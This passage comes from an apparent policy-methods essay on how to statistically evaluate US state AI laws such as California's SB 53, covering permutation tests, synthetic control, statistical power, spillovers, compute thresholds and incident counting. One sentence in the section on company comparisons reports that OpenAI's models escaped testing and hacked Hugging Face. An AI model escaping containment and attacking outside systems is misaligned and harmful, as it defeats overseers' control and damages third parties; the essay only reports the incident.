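| False positives | 84% | 35% | 22% | 16% | 15% |

The calculation estimates the noise in the treated states from how far each one lies from their average. A single treated state is its own average, so the distance is zero and the formula treats the state as if it had no noise.

Timothy Conley and Christopher Taber proposed measuring the noise in the comparison states instead. The evaluator calculates how much each comparison state changed relative to the others, and the spread of those numbers shows how much a state tends to change without a law. If the treated state's estimate lies well outside that spread, the law probably had an effect. The method assumes that the treated state is about as noisy as the rest, which is often false for statewide averages because small states have more erratic rates. Alvarez and colleagues explain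 that the method therefore finds too many effects when the treated state is small and too few when it is large. Because California is large, an evaluator of its law would be more likely to miss an effect, unless they used a correction for population that Bruno Ferman and Cristine Pinto developed.

A permutation test uses nearly the same idea and works with few comparison states. The evaluator repeats the whole calculation for each state, treating it as the one with the law. Suppose the estimate is −4 for the state that passed the law, and one of the ten comparison states gets an estimate of 4 or more in either direction. Then two of the eleven estimates are at least that large, so the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the law did nothing, is 2/11, or 0.18.

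With one treated state and ten comparison states, the smallest possible p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09, which occurs when the treated state's estimate is the largest of all. So even a law that cut harm to zero would not pass a 5% test. With 20 comparison states, the minimum is 1/21, just under 0.05. A second treated state helps more than ten extra comparison states do. If two states adopt on the same day and ten don't, there are 66 possible pairs of states, so the smallest p-value is 1/66, or about 0.015.

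Bertrand and colleagues also recommended comparing a law's estimated effect with the estimates for placebo laws, and reported that this works whatever the sample size. But it works only if the states are interchangeable, and they are not when a legislature acts because its state is unusual.

When several states have the law, another kind of test does not assume that they are as noisy as the comparison states. It uses the probability that the treated states' separate estimates would all have the same sign if each sign were a coin toss. That probability is 2 in 32, or 0.06, with five states and 2 in 64, or 0.03, with six, so a 5% test needs at least six treated states, and only three states have frontier AI laws.

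Those three start at different dates, and *Extensions for Inference in Difference-in-Differences with Few Treated Clusters* (Alvarez and Ferman, 2023) adapts the tests to staggered starts. Neighbouring states also tend to have good and bad years together. *Inference in Difference-in-Differences with Few Treated Units and Spatial Correlation* (Alvarez and Ferman, 2020) shows that some of these tests remain valid under mild correlation of this kind when there is one treated state, but may fail when there are more.

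### Synthetic control

All these tests take the estimate as given and measure how noisy it is. With a single treated state, the estimate also depends a lot on which states the evaluator uses for comparison. The synthetic control method, which Alberto Abadie, Alexis Diamond and Jens Hainmueller used in 2010 to study California's tobacco control programme, makes that choice by formula. It builds a weighted mix of comparison states that matches the treated state's history before the law as closely as possible, and uses the mix as the counterfactual. The weights can't be negative and must add up to one. Here is an invented case with two comparison states.

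| Incidents per 100,000 people | 3 years before | 2 years before | 1 year before | First year of law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated state | 8 | 11 | 15 | 16 |
| State A | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| State B | 14 | 20 | 30 | 44 |
| Three quarters A, one quarter B | 8 | 11 | 15 | 20 |

Harm was growing slowly in A, fast in B, and at a rate in between in the treated state. The mix of A and B matches the treated state's history exactly and then reaches 20, while the treated state reaches 16, so the estimated effect is 16 − 20 = −4. Difference-in-differences with a plain average of A and B would produce an estimate of −7, because it would give too much weight to B's rapid growth.

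To judge whether −4 is more than noise, the evaluator runs a placebo test. They build a synthetic version of each comparison state, from the other comparison states, and see how large a gap opens up in a place where no law began. This is a permutation test, so the floor of 1/11 applies again. (Some states are hard to match and will show big gaps anyway, so evaluators usually judge each gap after the law against how well the mix fitted before it.)

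*Choosing an analytic approach* (Stone, Schuler and colleagues, 2025), a guide to state policy evaluation, points out that synthetic control, unlike ordinary difference-in-differences, can deal with influences that change over time, because it matches the treated state's whole path before the law with a weighted mix of other states. This advantage depends on a long path. With 40 comparison states and three years of annual data, there are far more weights than data points, and some mix will fit almost perfectly by luck. The fit then shows very little about whether the mix would have kept tracking the treated state without the law.

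The method also works poorly for outliers. A weighted average of other states can't exceed the highest of them, so if California has more AI incidents per person than any other state, no mix will match it. An extension called augmented synthetic control allows some negative weights and corrects the remaining mismatch with a regression. Another version handles several states whose laws start on different dates. *Statistical methods to estimate the impact of gun policy on gun violence* (2024) shows how to use both synthetic control and difference-in-differences in that setting, using laws on carrying guns in public as an example.

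### How long it takes to see an effect

An evaluation can miss a real effect as well as find one that isn't there. Its statistical power, the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if one exists, depends on how often the harm happens.

Suppose a group of treated states would have 10 incidents a year without a law, and somehow the evaluator knows this for certain. If incidents happen independently at a steady average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of exactly k incidents when the average is m is

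P(k) = m^k × e^(−m) / k!

The evaluator concludes that the law reduced incidents only if the count is at or below a cutoff, chosen so that this would happen at most 5% of the time if the law did nothing. With an average of 10 incidents, the chance of 4 or fewer is 2.9% and the chance of 5 or fewer is 6.7%, so the cutoff is 4. If the law halves the average to 5, the chance of 4 or fewer is 44%, and the evaluator would miss the effect the other 56% of the time.

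| Years of data | Expected without the law | Cutoff | Power if the law halves incidents | Power if it cuts them by a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 44% | 13% |
| 2 | 20 | 12 | 79% | 27% |
| 3 | 30 | 20 | 92% | 35% |

Researchers usually want power of at least 80%. A law that halves incidents gets there in a little over two years, while one that prevents a quarter of them needs about nine. (That bears on how long a sunset clause should allow.)

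These figures are optimistic because they assume a known baseline, which nobody has for certain. If the evaluator had to estimate it from a comparison group where 10 incidents a year are also expected, the 44% would fall to about 28%. Incidents also come in bunches, since one bad software update can cause a dozen, and this makes the yearly count vary more than the formula allows.

Low power also exaggerates the effects that reach significance. In the first year, a drop is significant only if there are 4 or fewer incidents, an apparent cut of at least 60%. So if the law really prevents a quarter of incidents, the evaluator will report either no significant effect or one more than twice as large as the true effect. If legislators hear only about significant results, they will overestimate what the law does.

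### Gun laws and opioid laws

Researchers at RAND, a non-profit research organisation, measured these problems on real data in *Evaluating Methods to Estimate the Effect of State Laws on Firearm Deaths* (Schell, Griffin and Morral, 2018). They took every state's gun deaths from 1979 to 2014 and assigned imaginary laws to 3, 15 or 35 states at random dates. In some runs the laws had no effect. In others, the researchers altered the death counts as if the laws raised or lowered deaths by about 3%, or 1,000 deaths a year if every state had such a law. They tested more than 100 ways of estimating the effect, with 5,000 simulated data sets for each condition.

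A standard difference-in-differences regression, weighted by population, had a false positive rate of 62%, and clustering standard errors by state reduced it to 20%. After all the methods were corrected to have a false positive rate of exactly 5%, their average power was 5% with three states, 12% with 15 and 21% with 35. Chance alone would produce a significant result in the right direction 2.5% of the time.

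The significant results were also unreliable. With three states and a law that took five years to reach full effect, 18% of the significant estimates from the best method had the wrong sign, so a law that saved lives appeared to increase deaths, or the reverse. The share was as high as 37% for other methods. Essentially every significant estimate was larger than the true effect.

Their preferred method predicts each state's deaths from its deaths the year before and looks for a jump when the law takes effect. Its false positive rate was only 3%, and its power reached 50% when 35 states had a law that worked immediately, but was 8% with three states. Getting the start of the effect wrong by a year can also completely change the result. That would be a problem for AI laws, because companies may comply months early or an agency may take a year to begin enforcement.

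*Moving beyond the classic difference-in-differences model* (Griffin, Schuler and colleagues, 2021) repeated the exercise with opioid deaths from 1999 to 2016, using 1, 5, 15 or 30 treated states and effects of 5%, 15% or 25%. The false positive rate for the classic regression reached 67%. With clustering and at least five treated states, it was still between 9% and 17%. The linear models had between 4% and 11% power to detect a 5% effect. With 30 treated states and a 25% effect, the classic regression, weighted by population, detected the effect 27% of the time, and the best model based on the previous year's deaths detected it 81% of the time. The choice of method therefore matters a lot when many states have a strong law, and much less when few do, because then no method works well.

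Both simulations were easier than evaluating real laws. The researchers assigned laws at random and knew exactly when each effect began. They also had decades of death records. No comparable records exist for AI incidents, many of which never enter any data set.

Low statistical power is a bigger problem when researchers can choose their method freely. In *Justify your model*, Schell, Morral and colleagues list seven published estimates of how laws letting people carry guns in public affect murder, all from similar or identical data. The estimates run from a 5% decrease to a 7% increase, and one study got a 1% or a 6% increase depending on which regression it used. Schell and colleagues recommend using simulation to choose the method before looking at any results, and testing for significance only once about 20 states have a law. Of the AI laws described earlier, only the election-deepfake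 laws have been adopted by that many states.

### Reporting probabilities instead of a pass or a fail

Both RAND teams suggest Bayesian methods. The evaluator starts with a prior, an estimate of how plausible each size of effect is before the data come in, and then updates it with the data. The result is a probability for each size of effect, with no pass-or-fail threshold.

Suppose that, in the invented example with 10 incidents a year, there are 5 in the first year of the law. That is above the cutoff of 4, so a significance test doesn't find an effect, and somebody will probably tell the legislature that there is no evidence the law works. But 5 incidents are 4.6 times as likely if the law halved the rate (probability 17.5%) as if it did nothing (3.8%). Someone who thought beforehand that those two possibilities were equally likely should now think there is an 82% chance that the law halved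 the rate. A sceptic who started at 20% should now be at 54%. These probabilities are more useful to a legislator deciding whether to renew the law than a result of "not significant".

Schell, Cefalu and colleagues (2020), in *Changes in Firearm Mortality Following the Implementation of State Laws*, estimated the effects of three kinds of gun law, both singly and together. They found a 0.98 probability that the more restrictive combination (a law requiring owners to keep guns from children, and no right-to-carry or stand-your-ground law) was associated with fewer gun deaths than the permissive one, and estimated the difference at 11%. The three laws together were likely to have a larger effect than any one of them, which made the effect easier to detect. Schell, Smart and colleagues (2024), in *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality*, extended the approach to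 more policies, again estimating effects both singly and together.

The result depends on the prior, as the sceptic's 54% shows, so a report should give results for several priors to let readers find the one closest to their own. Bayesian methods also can't make up for a lack of data. Schell and colleagues warn that with very few treated states, the result is likely to be close to the prior. That at least makes the lack of evidence visible, whereas with a significance test, 5% of useless laws will still appear effective or harmful.

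### Catastrophes

The frontier laws target events far rarer than 10 a year. Suppose that without a law, a catastrophe on the scale that California's law defines would happen once in 20 years on average, a rate of 0.05 a year. The probability of five years passing without one would be e^(−0.25), or 78%. If the law halved the rate, that probability would be e^(−0.125), or 88%.

So five years without a catastrophe are likely whether or not the law works. Someone who began with 50% confidence that the law halves the risk, and 50% that it does nothing, should be 53% confident after those five years that it halves the risk. If a catastrophe does happen in that time, their confidence should instead drop to about 35%, which is a bigger shift but far from proof that the law failed.

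Waiting longer is impractical. It would take 60 years without an event to pass the one-sided 5% test, and even a law that halved the rate would have only a 22% chance of producing a run that long. The calculation also assumes that the rate is known and constant, but the figure of 0.05 a year could be wrong by a factor of ten, and the rate is probably rising as models become more capable.

A law against catastrophes therefore has to be judged by intermediate outcomes that happen often enough to count, such as whether developers ran the safety tests they promised, how quickly they fixed dangerous flaws, and how many serious near misses they had. If there are 10 near misses a year, the figures in the power table apply to them, and an evaluator could notice a halving within two or three years, provided the law doesn't change how many get reported. Comparing states can't show that fewer near misses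 mean fewer catastrophes, so the evaluator would still need evidence for that from engineering or from investigations of particular incidents.

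## Which state AI laws leave a comparison group

All the calculations so far depend on the assumption that the law doesn't affect outcomes in the comparison state. But a company that changes its product to comply with one state's law may sell the changed product in other states too. An effect of one state's law on outcomes in another state is called a spillover.

A spillover can badly distort an estimate, as the earlier invented example of two states shows. Without any law, reports of harm per 100,000 people would have risen from 12 to 22 in one state and from 10 to 20 in its neighbour. The first state's law prevents 4 of those 22 reports, leaving 18. The estimate of the law's effect then depends on what companies do in the neighbouring state.

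| What companies do in the neighbouring state | Reports there after the law | Estimated effect | Both states' effects added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move their riskiest service there, which adds 2 reports | 22 | 6 − 12 = −6 | −2 |
| Nothing | 20 | 6 − 10 = −4 | −4 |
| Make most of the same changes, which prevents 3 reports | 17 | 6 − 7 = −1 | −7 |
| Make all the same changes, which prevents 4 reports | 16 | 6 − 6 = 0 | −8 |

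If the neighbour gets a share s of the law's effect, difference-in-differences estimates only (1 − s) times that effect. In this table, the estimate gets smaller as the two states' combined gain gets larger, so ranking the laws by their estimates would put them in exactly the wrong order. The newer estimators for staggered adoption don't help, because they exclude from the comparison group only the states that have enacted the law.

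### Local conduct and national products

Some AI laws govern things that happen in a particular place. Since 2025, Illinois has barred companies from offering AI therapy without a licensed professional, and California has required a licensed clinician to make the decision when a health insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary. A job applicant rejected in Kansas has no right to the explanation that Colorado's law on automated decisions will require from January 2027, so outcomes in Kansas can indicate roughly what would happen in Colorado without the law.

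Kansas is only a rough comparison group for Colorado's law, because many employers operate in both states and buy the same software. Once a vendor has built a tool that explains rejections, switching it on for every customer may cost less than maintaining two versions. Before comparing any harms, an evaluator can check for this by sending similar applications to the same employers in Denver and Wichita and recording which ones get an explanation. If applicants in both cities get one, those employers' Kansas branches can't serve as a comparison. Businesses that operate in only one state are probably a better comparison, since a clinic that operates only in Wichita has no reason to follow Colorado law.

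Harm can also move between products. Someone in Illinois who can't get an AI therapy app may confide in a general-purpose chatbot instead, and a study of complaints about therapy apps would miss any harm from the chatbot and so overstate the law's benefit. Political deepfakes posted from anywhere can reach a state's voters.

The frontier laws leave much less of a comparison group, because a developer trains a model once and serves it everywhere. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the text covers any developer whose models are accessible to users in California, New York or Illinois, which means effectively every major frontier developer in the world. If SB 53 led a developer to test a model more carefully, people in Ohio have been using that model too. The share s is therefore close to 1, and a comparison of California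 with Ohio will give an estimate close to zero whether the law had a large effect or none. For the same reason, the year in which New York and Illinois could have served as comparison states for California is of little use, and Colorado, which has no frontier law, is no better as a comparison state.

Whistleblower protection may be an exception, since employment law usually depends on where someone works. In principle, an evaluator could compare a developer's staff in San Francisco with its staff in London. But SB 53 protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and there may be too few of them to compare.

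The three frontier laws also overlap. When New York's and Illinois's laws start on 1 January 2027, the same companies will have spent a year complying with nearly the same duties under California's SB 53. A before-and-after study of New York's law would estimate only what it adds to SB 53, which could be almost nothing even if New York's law would have had a large effect on its own. Suppose either law alone, or both together, would raise the share of developers that run a certain safety test from 50% to 80%. Before-and-after studies would attribute the whole 30-point increase to whichever law started first and none to the other.

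### What evaluators can still compare

If comparing states won't work for these laws, evaluators can try comparing companies above and below SB 53's $500 million revenue line. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), developers above the line must follow a safety framework, publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, and normally send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models every three months. Comparing the change in large developers with the change in small ones would estimate the effect of these extra duties, but not the effect of duties both groups share, such as reporting critical safety incidents.

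Economists can use a cutoff of this kind to estimate a law's effect by comparing companies just above and just below it, a method called regression discontinuity. A company with revenue of $510 million is unlikely to differ much from one with $490 million, so a sudden jump in safety practice at the cutoff is probably due to the law. But the method needs many companies close to the cutoff, and there are hardly any. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as the frontier developers that a House draft of June 2026 would subject to audits, and all four are far above the cutoff. If there were also two small developers, there would be 15 ways to pick two companies out of the six. The smallest p-value a permutation test could give would then be 1/15, or about 0.07, so even a perfect split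 between large and small companies would not be significant at the 5% level.

Evaluators could also follow companies whose revenue crosses the law's threshold. The law's extra duties depend on revenue in the preceding calendar year, so a developer that grows from $400 million in 2026 to $600 million in 2027 takes them on in January 2028. Illinois gives such a company 90 days before its first audit duty, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Each crossing works like a separate start date for the law. But a company whose revenue grows by half in a year is probably also hiring safety staff and signing up more cautious customers, and it can anticipate crossing the threshold.

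The lower group may not last as a comparison group either. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes a November 2026 report for the governor, which recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, along with independent testing and the power to shut models down. If the legislature agrees, small developers will no longer be exempt from the main duties.

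Comparing each company's practice before and after a duty starts requires no second group and works well for some outcomes. For example, nobody would have sent quarterly risk summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services before the office had a way to receive them. Companies would have filed about zero summaries without the law, so the number filed is the law's effect on filings.

Changes in safety practice are harder to attribute to a law, because companies change their practices for many reasons. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked for a stronger law after its own models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI would probably tighten its testing after such an incident whatever the law required, but a study comparing its testing in 2025 and 2027 would attribute the improvement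 to SB 53.

An evaluator could partly correct for this by comparing subjects within each company's documents. SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must address, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Companies also write about risks that the law doesn't list, such as bias or harm to children. If a shock like the Hugging Face incident made a company more careful about everything, both kinds of subject would get more attention, and the difference between the two increases would be a better estimate of the law's effect. That estimate would still be too high if the company moved people from the unlisted risks to the listed ones, and too low if it rewrote the whole document to the law's standard. The incident also concerned a risk close to the listed subjects, so it may have drawn more attention to them than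 to the unlisted ones.

The three statutes also differ in a few places, including their deadlines for reporting critical safety incidents. California gives developers 15 days after discovering an incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. From January 2027, a company that has to report to New York within three days will have little reason to wait another twelve to report to California. If the median time to report to California fell from ten days in 2026 to three in 2027, that would be decent evidence that the other states' deadlines had changed reporting in California, a kind of spillover that evaluators can rarely measure directly.

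This comparison has several problems. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on the same day, so the evaluator couldn't tell which one caused a change. The deadlines also run from different moments, since Levi and colleagues explain that Illinois's starts when a developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred. There may be only a handful of incidents a year. SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law and provides only for anonymised annual summaries, so the Office of Emergency Services would probably have to do the study itself.

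Illinois's audits are a more promising case. They start on 1 January 2028, the same day as the state's duty to publish a framework, but large developers will have had that duty in California for two years by then. The audits will be the main change, so a sudden improvement in how well companies follow their frameworks in 2028 would plausibly be due to them. Developers must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. But no auditor will have measured compliance in 2027, so a first report that finds 90% compliance won't show whether the figure was 60% or 90% before. Auditors could address this by applying the same checklist to each company's 2027 records. California has also just passed two laws on AI auditors and verification organisations. If they lead to compulsory testing in 2028, evaluators won't be able to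 separate the effects of the two states' rules.

### Which models the 10^26 line still reaches

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer reported that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less computing to train than the three laws' threshold of 10^26 operations (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan, 2026). SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well. According to a thread on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic's figure also includes that later training, so the two counts seem to cover the same computing.

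That doesn't free Anthropic from the law. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, a single model above the line, and the definition has no provision for losing that status later. One commenter in the same thread, Vladimir Nesov, thinks that Claude Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's strongest models, may well be above the line, and probably Opus 5.5 as well, while several earlier Opus models are probably below it. These are an outsider's guesses. Supposing they are right, the duties in SB 53 divide like this:

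| Duty | Does it reach a frontier developer's models below the line? |
|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No |
| Publish a report with each new model | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | No, though the law encourages it |
| Don't punish staff who report catastrophic dangers | Yes, for general-purpose models of any size |

A newcomer that reached the frontier without ever crossing the line would have no duties under SB 53 at all.

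A fixed computing threshold becomes less effective over time because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing. Suppose a model with some dangerous ability needs 3 × 10^26 operations in 2025, and the requirement falls to a third each year. The same ability takes 10^26 operations in 2026 and about 3.3 × 10^25 in 2027. A law that kept its threshold at 10^26 operations would cover the 2025 model and miss the 2027 one.

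Forecasters had worried about the opposite problem, that thresholds would cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimated that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group, concluded from its own projections that regulators would have to cope with a large number of covered models or raise their thresholds over time. Both problems can occur together, as the number of models above a threshold grows while capable ones appear below it. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of covered models but leave more of the capable models uncovered.

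Lowering the threshold also has drawbacks. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in November 2026 to a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 operations. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said it could burden smaller developers and is about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 operations associated with leading models. The 10^27 figure is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's unless leading models vary enormously in how much computing they used. Outsiders can't check this, because developers rarely publish those amounts.

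An evaluator could also compare models above and below the law's computing threshold within one company. If Anthropic tests its smaller models as thoroughly as its largest, either the law has changed little or the company has extended the law's effect to models outside its scope. To tell which, an evaluator would need to know how the company tested both groups before 2026. The comparison is also imperfect because the company decides how much computing each model gets and tends to test its most capable models most thoroughly anyway.

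A law's coverage threshold can also distort a simple count of incidents. Suppose ten models above the threshold had 20 serious incidents in 2026. In 2027 the same companies again run ten models and have 20 serious incidents, but only four of the models are above the threshold, and those four account for 8 of the incidents. The number of incidents the law counts has fallen by 60%, even though the models are no safer.

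### When the definition itself moves

California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consider similar federal and international thresholds, whether a company can tell in advance that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. Kaplan's disclosure illustrates why the last criterion matters, since even close observers were guessing until December.

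Under the final law, the department can recommend changes to the definitions, but only the legislature can make them. Earlier versions of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million, required audits and let the attorney general adjust the definitions, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Changing the definitions through legislation is slower, but it helps evaluators because each change will come with a bill and a date.

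Changing a law's compute threshold would distort any study that defines its treated group as whoever the law covers. If the legislature lowered the threshold to 10^25 operations in 2028, the law would cover many smaller and probably less dangerous models, and the average risk per covered model would fall even if no model had become safer. An evaluator can avoid this by listing the companies and models covered on a fixed date and following that list even if the law changes. To keep trends in covered models comparable, the state could publish one year's figures under both the old and new definitions, as statisticians do to link a price index when they change its basket of goods.

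### How differences between states disappear

When states copy each other's laws, as New York and Illinois copied California's, companies have fewer rules to reconcile. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that if five or ten more states write their own definitions, the differing laws will become harder to comply with, and recommends aligning the definitions. It cites a Michigan bill with no computing threshold, which would cover any company that had spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model.

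The Michigan bill would make evaluation easier because it would cover companies that spend heavily but stay under 10^26 operations. For the first time, a group of developers would have Michigan's duties but not those of the other states. This difference between state laws would also impose costs on companies.

SB 53 also removes some variation within California. It overrides any local rule adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so San Francisco can't try a stricter version.

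Colorado's first AI act never took effect, so no one can estimate what its duty of care would have done in force. The state enacted SB 24-205 in May 2024, and it would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026 and then, in May 2026, replaced it with the narrower disclosure law.

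The abandoned act will still affect estimates of its successor's effect. Some companies presumably spent part of those two years reviewing their hiring and lending tools, which may have reduced unfair decisions before the new law starts in January 2027. An evaluator who uses 2026 as the baseline would then underestimate the total effect of Colorado's AI legislation. Data from before May 2024, where they exist, would avoid this problem.

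Preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, could remove the differences between states' AI laws all at once. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered onerous. An executive order can't override a state law by itself, because that takes Congress, a court, or an agency using powers Congress has given it. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move towards preemption since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

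In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would displace state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The displaced laws would be those related to AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The bill would require twice-yearly audits of the leading developers. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, Tech Times reported.

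Congress has not passed a general law preempting state AI laws. After the November midterm elections, Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard is possible. The main court dispute is over Colorado, which Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* calls the test case.

### Exported costs and available experiments

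Opponents of state regulation object that a law like SB 53 burdens people in other states. About one American in nine lives in California, so most of the people who would face slower releases or higher prices had no vote on the law. If several states pass such laws with different rules, a developer has to meet the strictest version of each rule. Brandeis's case for state experiments depended on their posing no risk to the rest of the country, and a state law that changes a product everywhere doesn't meet that condition.

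Defenders of state laws answer that the benefits also reach other states, and that these laws are the only experiments available while Congress hasn't acted. Ziosi and colleagues argue that California's experience can offer real-world evidence for federal policy. That is plausible for some questions that don't require a comparison state, such as whether companies can report incidents within 15 days or whether regulators learn anything useful from the published frameworks.

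The spillover that opponents complain about also undermines comparisons between states. The more other states share SB 53's costs and benefits, the less a study of California and its neighbours can reveal about either. A federal law limited to AI development would therefore mostly displace the statutes that are hardest to evaluate by comparing states, and would leave laws on hiring, insurance and therapy in place. A broader law would displace those too, and with them the best comparison groups. The effect on evaluation thus depends heavily on how Congress defines "development". For instance, a rule on how a company trains a chatbot to talk to children might or might not count.

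### Studying a repeal or a federal freeze

Removing a law can be as informative as passing one. If Congress preempted every state's chatbot disclosure law on the same day, states that never had one would be the comparison group. An evaluator could use difference-in-differences to test whether harm rose more in the states that lost their law. The timing would make the comparison more credible, because legislatures often pass or repeal a law in response to what is happening in their own state, whereas the date of federal preemption wouldn't depend on recent events in any one state.

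However, repealing a law may not fully reverse the effect of adopting it. Suppose a disclosure law prevented 4 reports per 100,000 people when it started, but reports rise by only 1 per 100,000 in the year after it ends because most businesses keep the notices the law led them to adopt. Someone who studied only the repeal would wrongly conclude that the law had done little.

A three-year freeze on state AI laws would offer two chances to measure their effects, one when it began and another when it expired, if the laws then came back into force. But the House draft would have introduced federal audits along with the freeze, so an estimate for the frontier laws would combine the effect of losing state rules with that of gaining federal ones. The change would also have reached every developer at once, leaving only a before-and-after comparison, with its problems. For laws on local conduct, a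 freeze without new federal duties would allow the cleanest study, but if those laws work, it would also leave people without their protection for three years.

The data might also disappear, because a statute's reporting duty ends when the statute stops applying. An evaluator who relied on those reports would lose them just as the comparison became useful, but court filings, insurance claims and complaints to general consumer agencies would continue.

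Lawsuits may provide a better natural experiment. When a judge suspends a law, the date depends on legal arguments and the court's calendar, which have little to do with how much harm AI is causing in that state. If x.AI's challenge delayed Colorado's law by a year, an evaluator would have another year without the law in force to compare with later years. The evaluator could also check whether companies that had prepared for January 2027 went ahead with their notices anyway, which would help separate effects that came before enforcement from those that depend on the law being in force.

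## Counting AI harms

The methods described so far start from a table of outcomes, such as reports of harm per 100,000 people. For most AI harms, nobody has a reliable table. Evaluators have lists of incidents that somebody noticed and wrote down, and the length of such a list depends on three things:

recorded incidents = use × harm per unit of use × reporting rate

Use might be measured in conversations, loan decisions or miles driven. The reporting rate is the share of real incidents that enter the data. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) splits incident counts in the same way, using an idea from epidemiology, where doctors also detect only some of the cases in a population of unknown size.

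A law can change how much people use AI, how often that use causes harm, and how much of the harm is recorded. Suppose a state requires businesses to disclose that they use chatbots and to report any harmful conversations they learn about. Some people stop using the chatbots, others use them more carefully, and more of the remaining harms are recorded.

| | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
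| Conversations | 1,000,000 | 900,000 |
| Harms per 100,000 conversations | 10 | 8.3 |
| Harms | 100 | 75 |
| Reporting rate | 20% | 35% |
| Recorded cases | 20 | 26 |
| Recorded cases per 100,000 conversations | 2.0 | 2.9 |

The law prevented a quarter of the harms, but recorded cases rose by almost a third. Relative to use, they rose by 46%, which makes the law look even worse. The law would have had to prevent 43% of the harms to keep recorded cases at 20.

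A comparison state doesn't solve this. If its reporting rate stays at 20% and nothing else changes there, its count stays at 20, and the difference-in-differences estimate is that the law added 6 cases. An event study would show a flat line before the law and a jump when it starts, just as it would if harm had really increased. The bias can also go the other way. If a law punishes companies for incidents and they respond by hiding more of them, a fall in the reporting rate from 20% to 15% will look like a 25% cut in harm.

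Epidemiologists sometimes estimate the reporting rate by comparing two lists, a method called capture-recapture. Suppose the agency has 20 cases, local hospitals have 15, and 3 are on both lists. The agency has found a fifth of the hospitals' cases, so it has probably found about a fifth of all cases, which makes the total about 100. Suppose that after the law the agency has 26 cases, the hospitals have 12, and 4 are on both lists. The estimated total is then 26 × 12 / 4 = 78, close to the true 75. But with 3 cases on both lists, the estimate would have been 104, and the law would seem to have had no effect. The method also assumes that being on one list doesn't make a case more likely to be on the other. Severe cases tend to be on both, so the method usually overstates the reporting rate and understates the total.

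### The self-driving car record

California has an unusually good record for one AI product, autonomous vehicles. Its Department of Motor Vehicles requires every company testing them on public roads to report each collision within ten days and its total autonomous miles every year, with penalties for companies that don't. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) used this record to check the AI Incident Database, a crowdsourced catalogue that relies mostly on press coverage.

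The database had 75 self-driving incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, based on 565 reports. In the period both sources cover, it never had more than 4 incidents in a month, while the department received up to 22 collision reports in a month. The monthly correlation between the two was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. (The paper counts 85 overlapping months, but the dates it gives, January 2019 to February 2025, span 74.) Because press coverage may lag behind collisions, the researchers also shifted one series by up to six months in either direction. The highest correlation was 0.199, with the press two months behind, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

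They also tested whether the press data could at least show what stage a risk had reached. They defined six phases, from no evidence of incidents through rapid expansion to rare and under control, and applied the same rules to both sources. The two agreed in 15.3% of months. Chance alone would produce agreement in 9.7%, because some phases are more common than others. Cohen's kappa expresses the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

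kappa = (15.3 − 9.7) / (100 − 9.7) = 0.062

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The press database had no incidents in 54% of the months, while the department received at least one collision report every month.

The two sources also differ on the biggest event in the period. In October 2023 a car run by the robotaxi company Cruise reportedly struck a pedestrian and dragged them 20 feet, and Cruise paused its operations. Its collisions in the department's record fell to nearly zero, but the press-based measure was higher in the six months after the pause than in the six months before, because coverage surged. The rise was well within the noise, but someone evaluating the pause with only press data could have concluded that it made the cars more dangerous.

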